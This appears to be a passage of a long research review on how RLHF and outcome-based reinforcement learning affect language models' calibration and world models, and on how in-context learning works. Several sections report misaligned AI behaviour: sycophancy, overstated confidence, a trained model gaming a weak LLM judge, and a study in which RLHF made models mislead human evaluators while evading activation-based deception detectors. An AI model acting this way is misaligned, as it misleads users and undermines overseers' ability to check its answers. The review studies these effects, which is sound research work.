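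Three versions of the same Mistral model show that DPO is responsible for the poor calibration. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't.

Calibration is a limited measure of knowledge, however. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect a base model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, because a model that matches its training text will be confidently wrong there. They also found that step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on maths problems, even in base models, which became *under*confident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead found strong overconfidence in every base model it tested on mathematical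 reasoning, with confidence exceeding accuracy by more than 0.3 on average. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks made it worse. The results may differ because the two papers measured confidence differently, but either way RLHF isn't the only source of miscalibration.

A different kind of damage is greater sensitivity to how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat on several paraphrases of the same questions. A model that understood the question would give the same probabilities for every paraphrase, but Llama 2-Chat's answers depended more on the wording than Llama 2's did. This resembles the incoherence that Vafa and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4 equivalent descriptions of a seating plan, and it is harder to dismiss as a change of style. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of models released in 2023.

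### Getting the confidence back

A newer model shows that at least some of the loss is reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers took Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning, and trained copies on the same data with different methods. The supervised copy, which learned from the model's own correct solutions, ended with an average gap of 0.034 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.135 for a copy given more reinforcement learning. DPO gave results similar to reinforcement learning. The original training had apparently left the model with much of what it needed to judge its answers, but the new training included practice at judging them, so the improvement may not be purely a recovery.

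An easier method is to ask the model how sure it is. A post-trained model might state a sensible figure even if its token probabilities are too extreme. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that stated confidence also tends to be too high, perhaps because models imitate how people talk about certainty. It also cites evidence that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, which would train models to overstate their confidence.

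According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The evidence for the answer is the same in both cases, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong.

### Answers that please and answers that persuade

RLHF can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts are. If two people ask whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and one mentions having always believed that it is, a sycophantic model tells that person "yes" and the other "no". The model can still give the correct answer to someone who expresses no opinion, but its answers now depend on what the user believes as well as on the facts. As a result, a user who mentions a belief in order to check it is the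 most likely to get a false answer.

RLHF can produce sycophancy even when the reinforcement learning works correctly. If raters prefer agreement even slightly, the reward model learns to score it higher, and with a weak KL penalty, small differences in reward become large differences in the probability of a response. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still lists sycophancy among the effects of RLHF, although it relies on research from 2024 for this claim.

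A more troubling possibility is that RLHF teaches a model to make its errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a test of this on programming problems (APPS) and questions about reading passages (QuALITY). The researchers trained models with a reward based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Human evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions.

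After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. This deception was unintended, and methods that can detect deliberately planted deception by examining a model's activations didn't work on it.

This experiment tested what people came to believe, so it doesn't show that the models knew less after training. But it undermines the idea that human feedback will steadily correct a model's picture of the world. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, raters will make more mistakes in the next round of comparisons, and the reward model will learn from them, just as it did from the rater who believed the myth about the Great Wall. More time or better tools might help evaluators, and newer models may make fewer errors, but training would still reward models for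 convincing the rater.

### Guessing

Raters who prefer confident answers to hedged ones also encourage a model to guess when it lacks the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that raters often have this preference. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing too.

Recent models still seldom mark their guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging therefore carried some information about accuracy, but it was of little use to a reader because 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong. Some questions left out a detail that the answer depended on, such as which of several people or places the question was about. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and in only 27 did they first mention the missing detail or state what they were assuming.

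These figures don't show how much of the problem comes from RLHF, because they include no comparison with base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements begin in pretraining. If nothing in the text allows a model to distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one, a model that has learned the text well will sometimes produce the false one. Suppose a base model gives each month a one-in-twelve probability of being an obscure poet's birth month. It is perfectly calibrated, but when asked to complete the poet's biography, it will name a single month and be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but that the usual scoring rewards guessing instead.

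## What changes when the reward comes from outcomes instead of human judgement?

In RLHF, a rater who believes the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space will teach it to the model, because the reward depends on the rater's opinion. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) regard this reliance on "human prejudgement" as a basic weakness of human feedback. An expert judges a model's medical advice or experimental plan before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way can't discover a better strategy if its raters don't recognise it as better. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that measure what happened after the model acted, such as exam results for a tutoring system or the tensile strength of a new material.

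They illustrate the point with the history of physics. A model trained 5,000 years ago on human reasoning and expert answers might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from spirits to Newton's mechanics by making predictions and checking them, and more opinions from the same experts wouldn't have helped.

Human reports can still count as outcomes, as when someone says a cake was tasty after eating it. A chef who only reads the recipe and expects the cake to be tasty is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton would also let users choose which results matter. For example, a request to "improve my fitness" might become a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps.

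The contrast is slightly overstated, because the chef's opinion comes from years of baking and so carries second-hand information about real cakes. The paper's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker is fast and never wrong, whereas exam results take months and depend on a lot besides the tutor.

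Outcome training can also change what a model observes. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) point out in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* that the next state in RLHF is just the text so far plus one more token. In their experiments, a model moved through a small grid world using six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and a separate program determined what it observed next. Such a model gets new data about how its surroundings respond as well as a new reward, so either could explain an improvement.

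### Predicting the next state

The most direct way to reward world modelling is to have the model predict what an action will do, then compare the prediction with what happened. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, did this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for training on automatically checked results. If $s'$ is the real next state and $\hat s'$ the predicted one, the reward is

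$$R = \pm D(\hat s', s'),$$

where $D$ is any measure of how well the two match, with a minus sign if lower values are better.

Their main test used 31 text games. The model read a description of the game, its current state and an action, then predicted the new state, the game's reward and whether the game was over. In the simplest version, it earned 1 if all of this was exactly right and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned two small reasoning models on answers written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Without this step, reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward, because the smaller of the two got only 0.08% of predictions right when the action changed something.

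| Model | Action changed nothing | Action changed something | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, supervised | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, supervised | 65.9% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 83.1% | 40.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The last column makes the improvement look better than it is. The figures imply that about 59% of the test actions changed nothing, so a program that always copied out the current state would get roughly 59% of predictions right, more than the smaller model did after reinforcement learning. Knowing that a locked door won't open is real knowledge of a game, but the middle column is a harder test of a world model. There, reinforcement learning added about nine percentage points to each model, and both stayed well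 behind GPT-4. (A reward designed around the structure of the task raised the smaller model's overall score to 63.2%, again mostly on actions that changed nothing.)

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict how a web page changes after a click. Its F1 score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. This score combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of real changes that the model predicted. An agent that used this model to compare possible clicks completed 14.3% of its tasks, up from 12.1%.

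These comparisons don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the training data. In the text games, the supervised stage used another model's answers, while reinforcement learning compared predictions with what happened in the games. So part of the gain may come from the recorded outcomes, and ordinary next-token training on those outcomes might have produced that part too.

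*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes the missing comparison. The model first acts in an environment and records what it sees after each action. It then goes back over the records, reasons about each action and predicts the next observation. An embedding model $E$, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, compares the prediction with the record. The reward is

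$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat s'), E(s')\big) < \tau_d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau_d$ is a fixed threshold. A prediction of "a mug and a pepper shaker on the table" can therefore earn the reward even if the environment phrased it differently. The researchers trained a second copy on the same records by next-token prediction. Neither copy received any reward for completing tasks at this stage.

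They tested the models on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on customer service with software tools ($\tau^2$-bench). The table shows the share of tasks the models completed before and after a further round of reinforcement learning that did reward task completion.

| World-model training | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | $\tau^2$-bench, before | $\tau^2$-bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
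| None | 13.0% | 81.0% | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| Next-token prediction | 2.8% | 80.4% | 27.9% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.6% | 87.9% | 38.8% | 43.7% |

The same records helped with one method but hurt with the other. Another copy, rewarded only for using the right format, barely improved (15.1% on ALFWorld), so format practice doesn't explain the result. After reinforcement learning on predictions, the share of invalid tool calls on $\tau^2$-bench also fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, although the reward didn't depend on whether calls were valid.

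However, the copy trained by next-token prediction may have fallen to 2.8% simply because it got worse at choosing actions, having trained only on writing observations. It probably didn't learn something false about kitchens. Its score on general knowledge questions also fell by ten points, compared with about two for the reinforced copy. Once both copies had practised the tasks, the difference was 7.5 points on ALFWorld and 3.4 on $\tau^2$-bench, and the second is within the experiment's margin of error. The methods also differed in that only the reinforced copy reasoned before predicting. So reinforcement seems to have helped, but by much less than the first column suggests.

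Next-token prediction can model environments well with the right data. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict state transitions as text in five environments. With enough training, the models captured how the environments behaved, and they improved predictably with more data and parameters. GPT-4o did 5.5% better at an online shopping task when such a model checked its actions. An agent for science experiments gained 15% when its reinforcement learning started from world-model training. The benefits depended on how much of the possible behaviour the data covered, much as the taxi-route models learned a better map of Manhattan from random walks.

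Zhu explains that the old objective can work here because, if the training data alternate between actions and results, the model has to predict results from actions, which is world modelling in the action-based sense. If a record gives the situation before and after an action and then names the action, the same objective trains the model to infer what someone did.

Text prediction has an advantage over reward for learning facts about an environment. A next-token loss uses every word of the observation, so a model can learn from one record that the drawer contained a knife. A reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit about each prediction. So it seems likely that the interaction data supply most of the new information and that reinforcement mainly helps the model use it while acting.

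One system rewards prediction and action together. In *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a molecule, predicts its properties, and only then gets the results from an automatic evaluator. The reward for each step is

$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\, s(x_t) + \alpha\,\big(1 - D(\hat o_t, o_t)\big),$$

where $s(x_t)$ is the molecule's score, $D$ measures the gap between predicted properties $\hat o_t$ and actual ones $o_t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much prediction counts. With a budget of 3,000 molecules, its best molecules scored 4.39 on average, compared with 4.21 for the best rival method, though the error margins overlap. A high $\alpha$ could also backfire, because the model can earn more by proposing molecules whose properties are easy to predict.

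### Forecasts that events settle

Games and simulators respond only as their programmers designed them to. Forecasting uses the real world as the judge. A model gives a probability that some event will happen, everyone waits, and the outcome determines the reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the reward for a forecast $\hat p$ is

$$R = -(\hat p - y)^2,$$

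where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared gap is known as the Brier score, and lower is better. The details of such a reward matter. One version gave a reward of −0.25 when the model failed to produce a valid forecast, which is exactly what a forecast of 50% always earns, so not answering cost no more than sitting on the fence. A stricter version gave −1.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts early gains at a modest 5–10% of the Brier score. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on past events, showing it only information from before each event. The training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The model then forecast better than a Qwen3 model about seven times its size.

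A model can improve its Brier score without getting better at telling which events will happen. Suppose it gives every event a probability of 90%, and 70% of them happen. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$. If it learns to give every event 70% instead, the score falls to 0.21, a 16% improvement, but it still can't tell which events are more likely. Since training also halved the calibration error in the Qwen3 experiment, some of the 27% improvement presumably came from this kind of correction.

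Outcomes also provide few facts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes one project that generated tens of thousands of questions from the news. Fifty thousand yes-or-no outcomes contain at most one bit each, or about six kilobytes in total. A model is more likely to learn general lessons from them, such as how often announced deadlines slip, than to gain much detailed knowledge.

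Another difficulty is that each event happens only once, so an event with a 70% chance is recorded as a 1 or a 0. If training repeats the same questions often enough, the model scores best on them by forecasting 100% or 0%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that forecasts drift towards these extremes, and takes this as a likely sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Xu et al. add that a model may learn to rationalise the outcome. Early stopping and a steady supply of new questions can help.

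Another problem with past events is that the answers may have been in the pretraining text, so a model could remember who won an election instead of forecasting it. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The model searches for evidence, makes a forecast and gets its reward when the question resolves. The loss excludes the retrieved text, so training changes how the model searches and reasons but doesn't teach it to reproduce the pages it found. After eight days of training, its forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions had improved. The trial was short, and Xu et al. note that such rewards are sparse and slow to arrive.

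### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score also works for questions that already have known answers. Rewarding only correctness on these questions doesn't discourage overconfidence. Suppose a model's best answer has a 0.7 probability of being right. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the model earns 0.7 on average, whether its stated confidence is 70% or 100%.

Now subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence $q$. When the answer is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

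$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.7$, the penalty averages 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at 1.0. The first term on the right is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so overstating and understating confidence both raise the average penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two parts into a single reward, $1 - (1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. It might seem that a model could exploit this by giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero, which incurs no penalty. They prove that this doesn't pay. With the best choice of $q$, the average reward is

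$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which is higher the likelier the answer is to be right. The absurd answer earns 0, and the answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49.

A penalty has this property only if it is limited for confident mistakes. Logarithmic loss, the formula behind next-token prediction, also favours accurate confidence, but it has no such limit. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state zero confidence in it, for a reward of 0.

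Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The table compares the base model with two copies, one trained with a reward for correct answers only and one with the Brier penalty added. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

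| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time and overestimated its accuracy by 37 percentage points, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on practically every answer. That confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The other copy was almost as accurate, and its stated confidence was lower when it was likely to be wrong. This carried over to the other datasets, but less completely.

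So reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration, even though post-training often does. Still, the model has mainly learned how reliable its existing knowledge and the information in the prompt are. The small gain in accuracy on other datasets is weak evidence that it learned any facts.

### Does reaching goals require a world model?

Rewards for outcomes train a model to reach goals, and perhaps a system can't become good at that without a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent always takes the same action in the same circumstances, and its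 chance of reaching any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a worn key that opens a lock on 70% of tries. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals: turn left and have the key work at most $k$ times in 50 tries, or turn right and have it work more than $k$ times. A competent agent turns right for small $k$ and left for large $k$. It switches at around $k = 35$, from which we can infer that the key works about 70% of the time. If the agent can handle 101 sub-goals and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most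 about 0.07.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For the same agent and an event with a probability of 0.001, it allows an error nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals they can reach in a single step. The actions of such an agent can be perfect and still give no information about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action.

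*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment. This brings it closer to language models, which sample their words and never observe the world directly. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

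The usefulness of language models for many tasks does not prove that they contain world models. The theorem applies only to an agent whose chance of reaching each goal of the required kind, in a particular environment, is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Even a small fraction is enough for an accurate estimate if the sequences of sub-goals are long enough, but the agent has to meet it for every one of those goals. Richens and colleagues did recover fairly accurate models from agents that failed some goals completely, but only in a random environment with only 20 states. A chatbot can answer questions about thousands of subjects without showing that it could reach long sequences of goals in any of them.

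The theorem's guarantee also depends on the environment. If the environment is just the text itself, the theorem guarantees only that the model "knows" the trivial rule that writing a word adds it to the text. The theorem would imply knowledge of kitchens only for an agent that reaches goals in kitchens.

Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent learned, so their result can't show whether a world model came from pretraining, RLHF or outcome rewards. They show only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. The agent might not plan with that information or have the simple, readable internal map that researchers found in Othello-GPT. But the theorem does give a reason to expect more world modelling from training on long tasks with real consequences than from training on single answers.

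### What this means for RLHF

Standard RLHF has no outcome signal unless raters check the facts. When a programmer runs a model's code before comparing two answers, the comparison reflects what the code did and not just the programmer's opinion of it. But the comparison data looks the same whether or not the programmer ran the code, so the reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Developers who want RLHF to improve a model's picture of the world should consider what raters do before they choose, and perhaps ask users later whether the advice worked.

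*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* also tested a version in which a large language model judged each prediction. Although the judge could see the real next observation, its verdicts were unreliable, and it sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses. When it could give partial credit, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, lower than with no training. Human raters might be harder to fool, but the experiments on misleading answers suggest that they too can accept a wrong answer even when they have time to check it.

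Adding a Brier penalty to RLHF wouldn't remove the need for outcomes either, because calculating the penalty requires a judgement of whether the answer was right. Suppose raters make that judgement, and 70% of them believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The model would get the most reward by answering "yes" with a stated confidence of 70%, which matches the share of raters who agree, even though the answer is false.

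## How does a model learn from its prompt?

A user can correct a model without training it. Even if RLHF has taught a model that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the model may answer correctly when the prompt includes an astronaut's report. The weights stay the same, so the improvement must come from how the network processes the new text.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. According to the Bayesian account, the examples in a prompt show the model which task from its pretraining to perform. According to the rival account, pretraining gives the model a general learning procedure, which it runs on the examples. The prompt *sea – mer, bread – pain, house –* fits the Bayesian account well, because it shows the model that the user wants French but doesn't teach it the word *maison*. If all in-context learning worked like this, a prompt could make a model use its knowledge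 more reliably but couldn't add to it.

### Choosing among familiar tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how likely one piece of text is to follow another. To predict the rest of a document, a model has to infer its concept from the opening sentences. The model can then infer a prompt's concept in the same way. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", because biographies often give a person's nationality after their name.

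If $\theta$ stands for a concept, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

By Bayes' rule, the weight $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ is proportional to the concept's starting probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Each new example shifts weight towards the concepts that predicted it.

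Suppose a prompt gives examples of positions on a rotated grid, where "up" means what people usually call "right". The model initially gives this rotated reading a probability of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. Each example is nine times as likely under the rotated reading as under the ordinary one, so it multiplies the odds by nine. After two examples the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of about 0.45. After three they are 729 to 99, or about 0.88. But if the model initially gives a reading a probability of zero, no number of examples can raise it.

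Even a very unlikely reading can therefore become likely quickly, as long as the model gives it some probability at the start. At the same rate, a reading that starts at one in a billion becomes the more likely one after ten examples. RLHF would have great difficulty with an answer that rare, because it can only reward answers that the model happens to produce, whereas a prompt supplies the evidence directly.

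Real prompts, however, don't read like ordinary documents. No biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and a model may take this transition as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still eventually makes the best possible predictions if each example adds more evidence for the right concept than the transition takes away. Longer examples help because both the questions and the answers contain evidence about the task.

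The proof also assumes that the right concept was among those in pretraining. Xie and colleagues tested what happens when it wasn't by generating about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and training small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed when the pretraining text had only one concept, which left nothing to infer, and when the text contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order.

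Five concepts are very few, so this failure is weak evidence about what would be new to a model trained on much of the internet. There is also some doubt about whether large language models follow Bayes' rule. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian who now gives some answer a probability of 0.3 should expect to give it 0.3, on average, after seeing one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement, known as the martingale property. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, rearranging the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The odd transitions may explain part of this, but much of the Bayesian account is probably only approximately true.

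### Running a learning algorithm

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, measures the error on some examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) shows that a network can get the same result in a forward pass, a single run from input to output that leaves the weights unchanged.

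Their main case is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a rule $y = Wx$, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the $N$ examples, with step size $\eta$, leads to the prediction

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}).$$

A transformer's attention layers can calculate this sum. Each layer compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier positions, weighted by how well they match. Here the comparison is $x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}$ and the information is $y_i$. Von Oswald and colleagues give exact weights that make one attention layer carry out one such step, using a simplified, linear form of attention without the usual normalisation of the comparisons.

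Further layers can carry out further steps. Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the new input is 4, and $\eta$ is 0.2. The right answer is 12. The first layer predicts 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) × 4 = 6. It also replaces the examples' values, 3 and 6, with the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3. The next layer applies the same formula to these errors and adds 3 to the prediction, and the layer after that adds 1.5, which brings it to 10.5. The "learning" takes place in the activations, which are computed afresh for each prompt.

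Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a one-layer network on thousands of regression problems, each with its own random rule, to see whether training would find this solution. The trained layer's predictions closely matched those of one gradient step, and its weights closely matched the solution's, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Deeper networks learned a better method than plain gradient descent. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

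In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubt that these results explain much of how large language models learn from their prompts. The regression networks were trained only to learn from examples, while language models are trained on ordinary text. The hand-built solution would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's weight matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. One of the solution's weights also depends on the number of examples, $N$, and nobody has explained how a network with fixed weights would adjust it for each prompt.

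Shen and colleagues also argue that the order of examples matters in a prompt but can't matter in ordinary gradient descent, which averages the error over all of them. They confirmed the effect of order in LLaMA-7B by putting eight labelled news stories in ten different orders. This rules out an exact match with that version of gradient descent, though a network could still use another learning algorithm that is sensitive to order. They also found that prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and they call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

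The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one describes what the network infers and the other describes how it calculates it. A network that has learned to do linear regression can find a slope that never occurred in its training, which looks like learning something new. A Bayesian would say that pretraining gave every slope some probability and the prompt selected one. Under either account, a network limited to straight lines cannot fit a curve.

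### Recognising a task and learning one

If a prompt only identifies a familiar task, wrong answers in its examples should do little harm. A film review followed by the word "positive" shows that the task is to judge sentiment, even if the reviewer hated the film. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the examples, usually 16 per prompt, with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

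Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the reviews with unrelated sentences typically lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Examples with every label wrong were still better than no examples, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly convey the format, the kind of text and the possible answers. This fits earlier evidence that a few examples can make a base model behave much like a fine-tuned one.

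Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give a model a new rule to learn, because every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the prompt but graded answers by the original ones. A model that ignored the flip would keep its usual accuracy, and one that learned it perfectly would score close to zero. The small models' accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a model in the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the flipped rule. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing, which may explain why Min and colleagues saw so little learning in the models they tested.

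The researchers also replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". A model can't rely on the usual meaning of these labels, so it has to learn from the examples what they stand for. This reduced accuracy only a little in large models but a lot in small ones. On one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion.

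Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning had mixed effects. It improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's performance with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" by 9.6%. But when every label in the prompt was flipped, the original PaLM models followed the flipped labels often enough that their accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned models never fell below chance because they relied more on the usual meanings of words. So one stage of post-training can make a model less likely to follow a prompt that contradicts what it learned earlier, though this was supervised training rather than RLHF, and text-davinci-002 could follow flipped labels despite its own post-training.

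*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates task recognition, where the model applies what it learned in pretraining, from task learning, where it picks up a new connection between inputs and labels from the prompt. In experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, task recognition alone gave reasonable results but didn't improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both.

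The label meanings learned in pretraining still influence larger models, though. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with as many examples in the prompt as the experiment allowed. This is compatible with the Bayesian account, since a strong prior takes more evidence to overcome. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) likewise argues that models adapt to flipped labels in a way consistent with Bayesian updating.

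Recognition and learning may depend on different mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), small transformers that had memorised their training tasks identified the current task with a circuit called a task recognition head. Transformers that could generalise used a circuit that collects statistics from the prompt about which symbols occur together. However, the recognition circuit can also generalise under stricter conditions. Wang, Tang and colleagues found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that models with more competition tend to be worse at in-context learning.

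### Rotated directions and colours

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested a larger change to a model's picture of the world than flipping two labels. They gave language models examples that matched words to positions in small grids written as text, then tested the models on grids of other sizes and shapes and on words left out of the examples. For instance, a model given examples of "north" and "east" had to identify "south" and "west". The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, could generalise in both ways to some extent, but GPT-2 models with around 100 million parameters could not.

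GPT-3 might have memorised similar grids from its training text, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole arrangement. This gave every word an unusual position but kept the relations between the words the same. According to AI-Scholar, a website that summarises research papers, GPT-3's first answer was right about 45% of the time in both the original and the rotated grids. It did worse when the words had random positions.

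Rotation is much easier than random assignment because anyone who knows how the four compass points are arranged, and that the grid has only been turned, can work out all four from a single example. With a random assignment, someone who has seen north and east must still guess which remaining position is south and which is west. The model already learned in pretraining how directions relate to one another, so the prompt for a rotated grid has to supply only the angle.

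The colour experiment works in the same way, but in three dimensions. Computers often describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, so orange is [255, 165, 0]. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes prompts that paired such codes with colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked for the names of codes from another part. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the reverse task, in which the model gives codes for names. The rotated version gave every name the wrong code but kept neighbouring colours next to each other. The right name was among GPT-3's top three answers 36% of the time with both the original and the rotated codes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that the experiment used random rearrangements of the colours as a further control.

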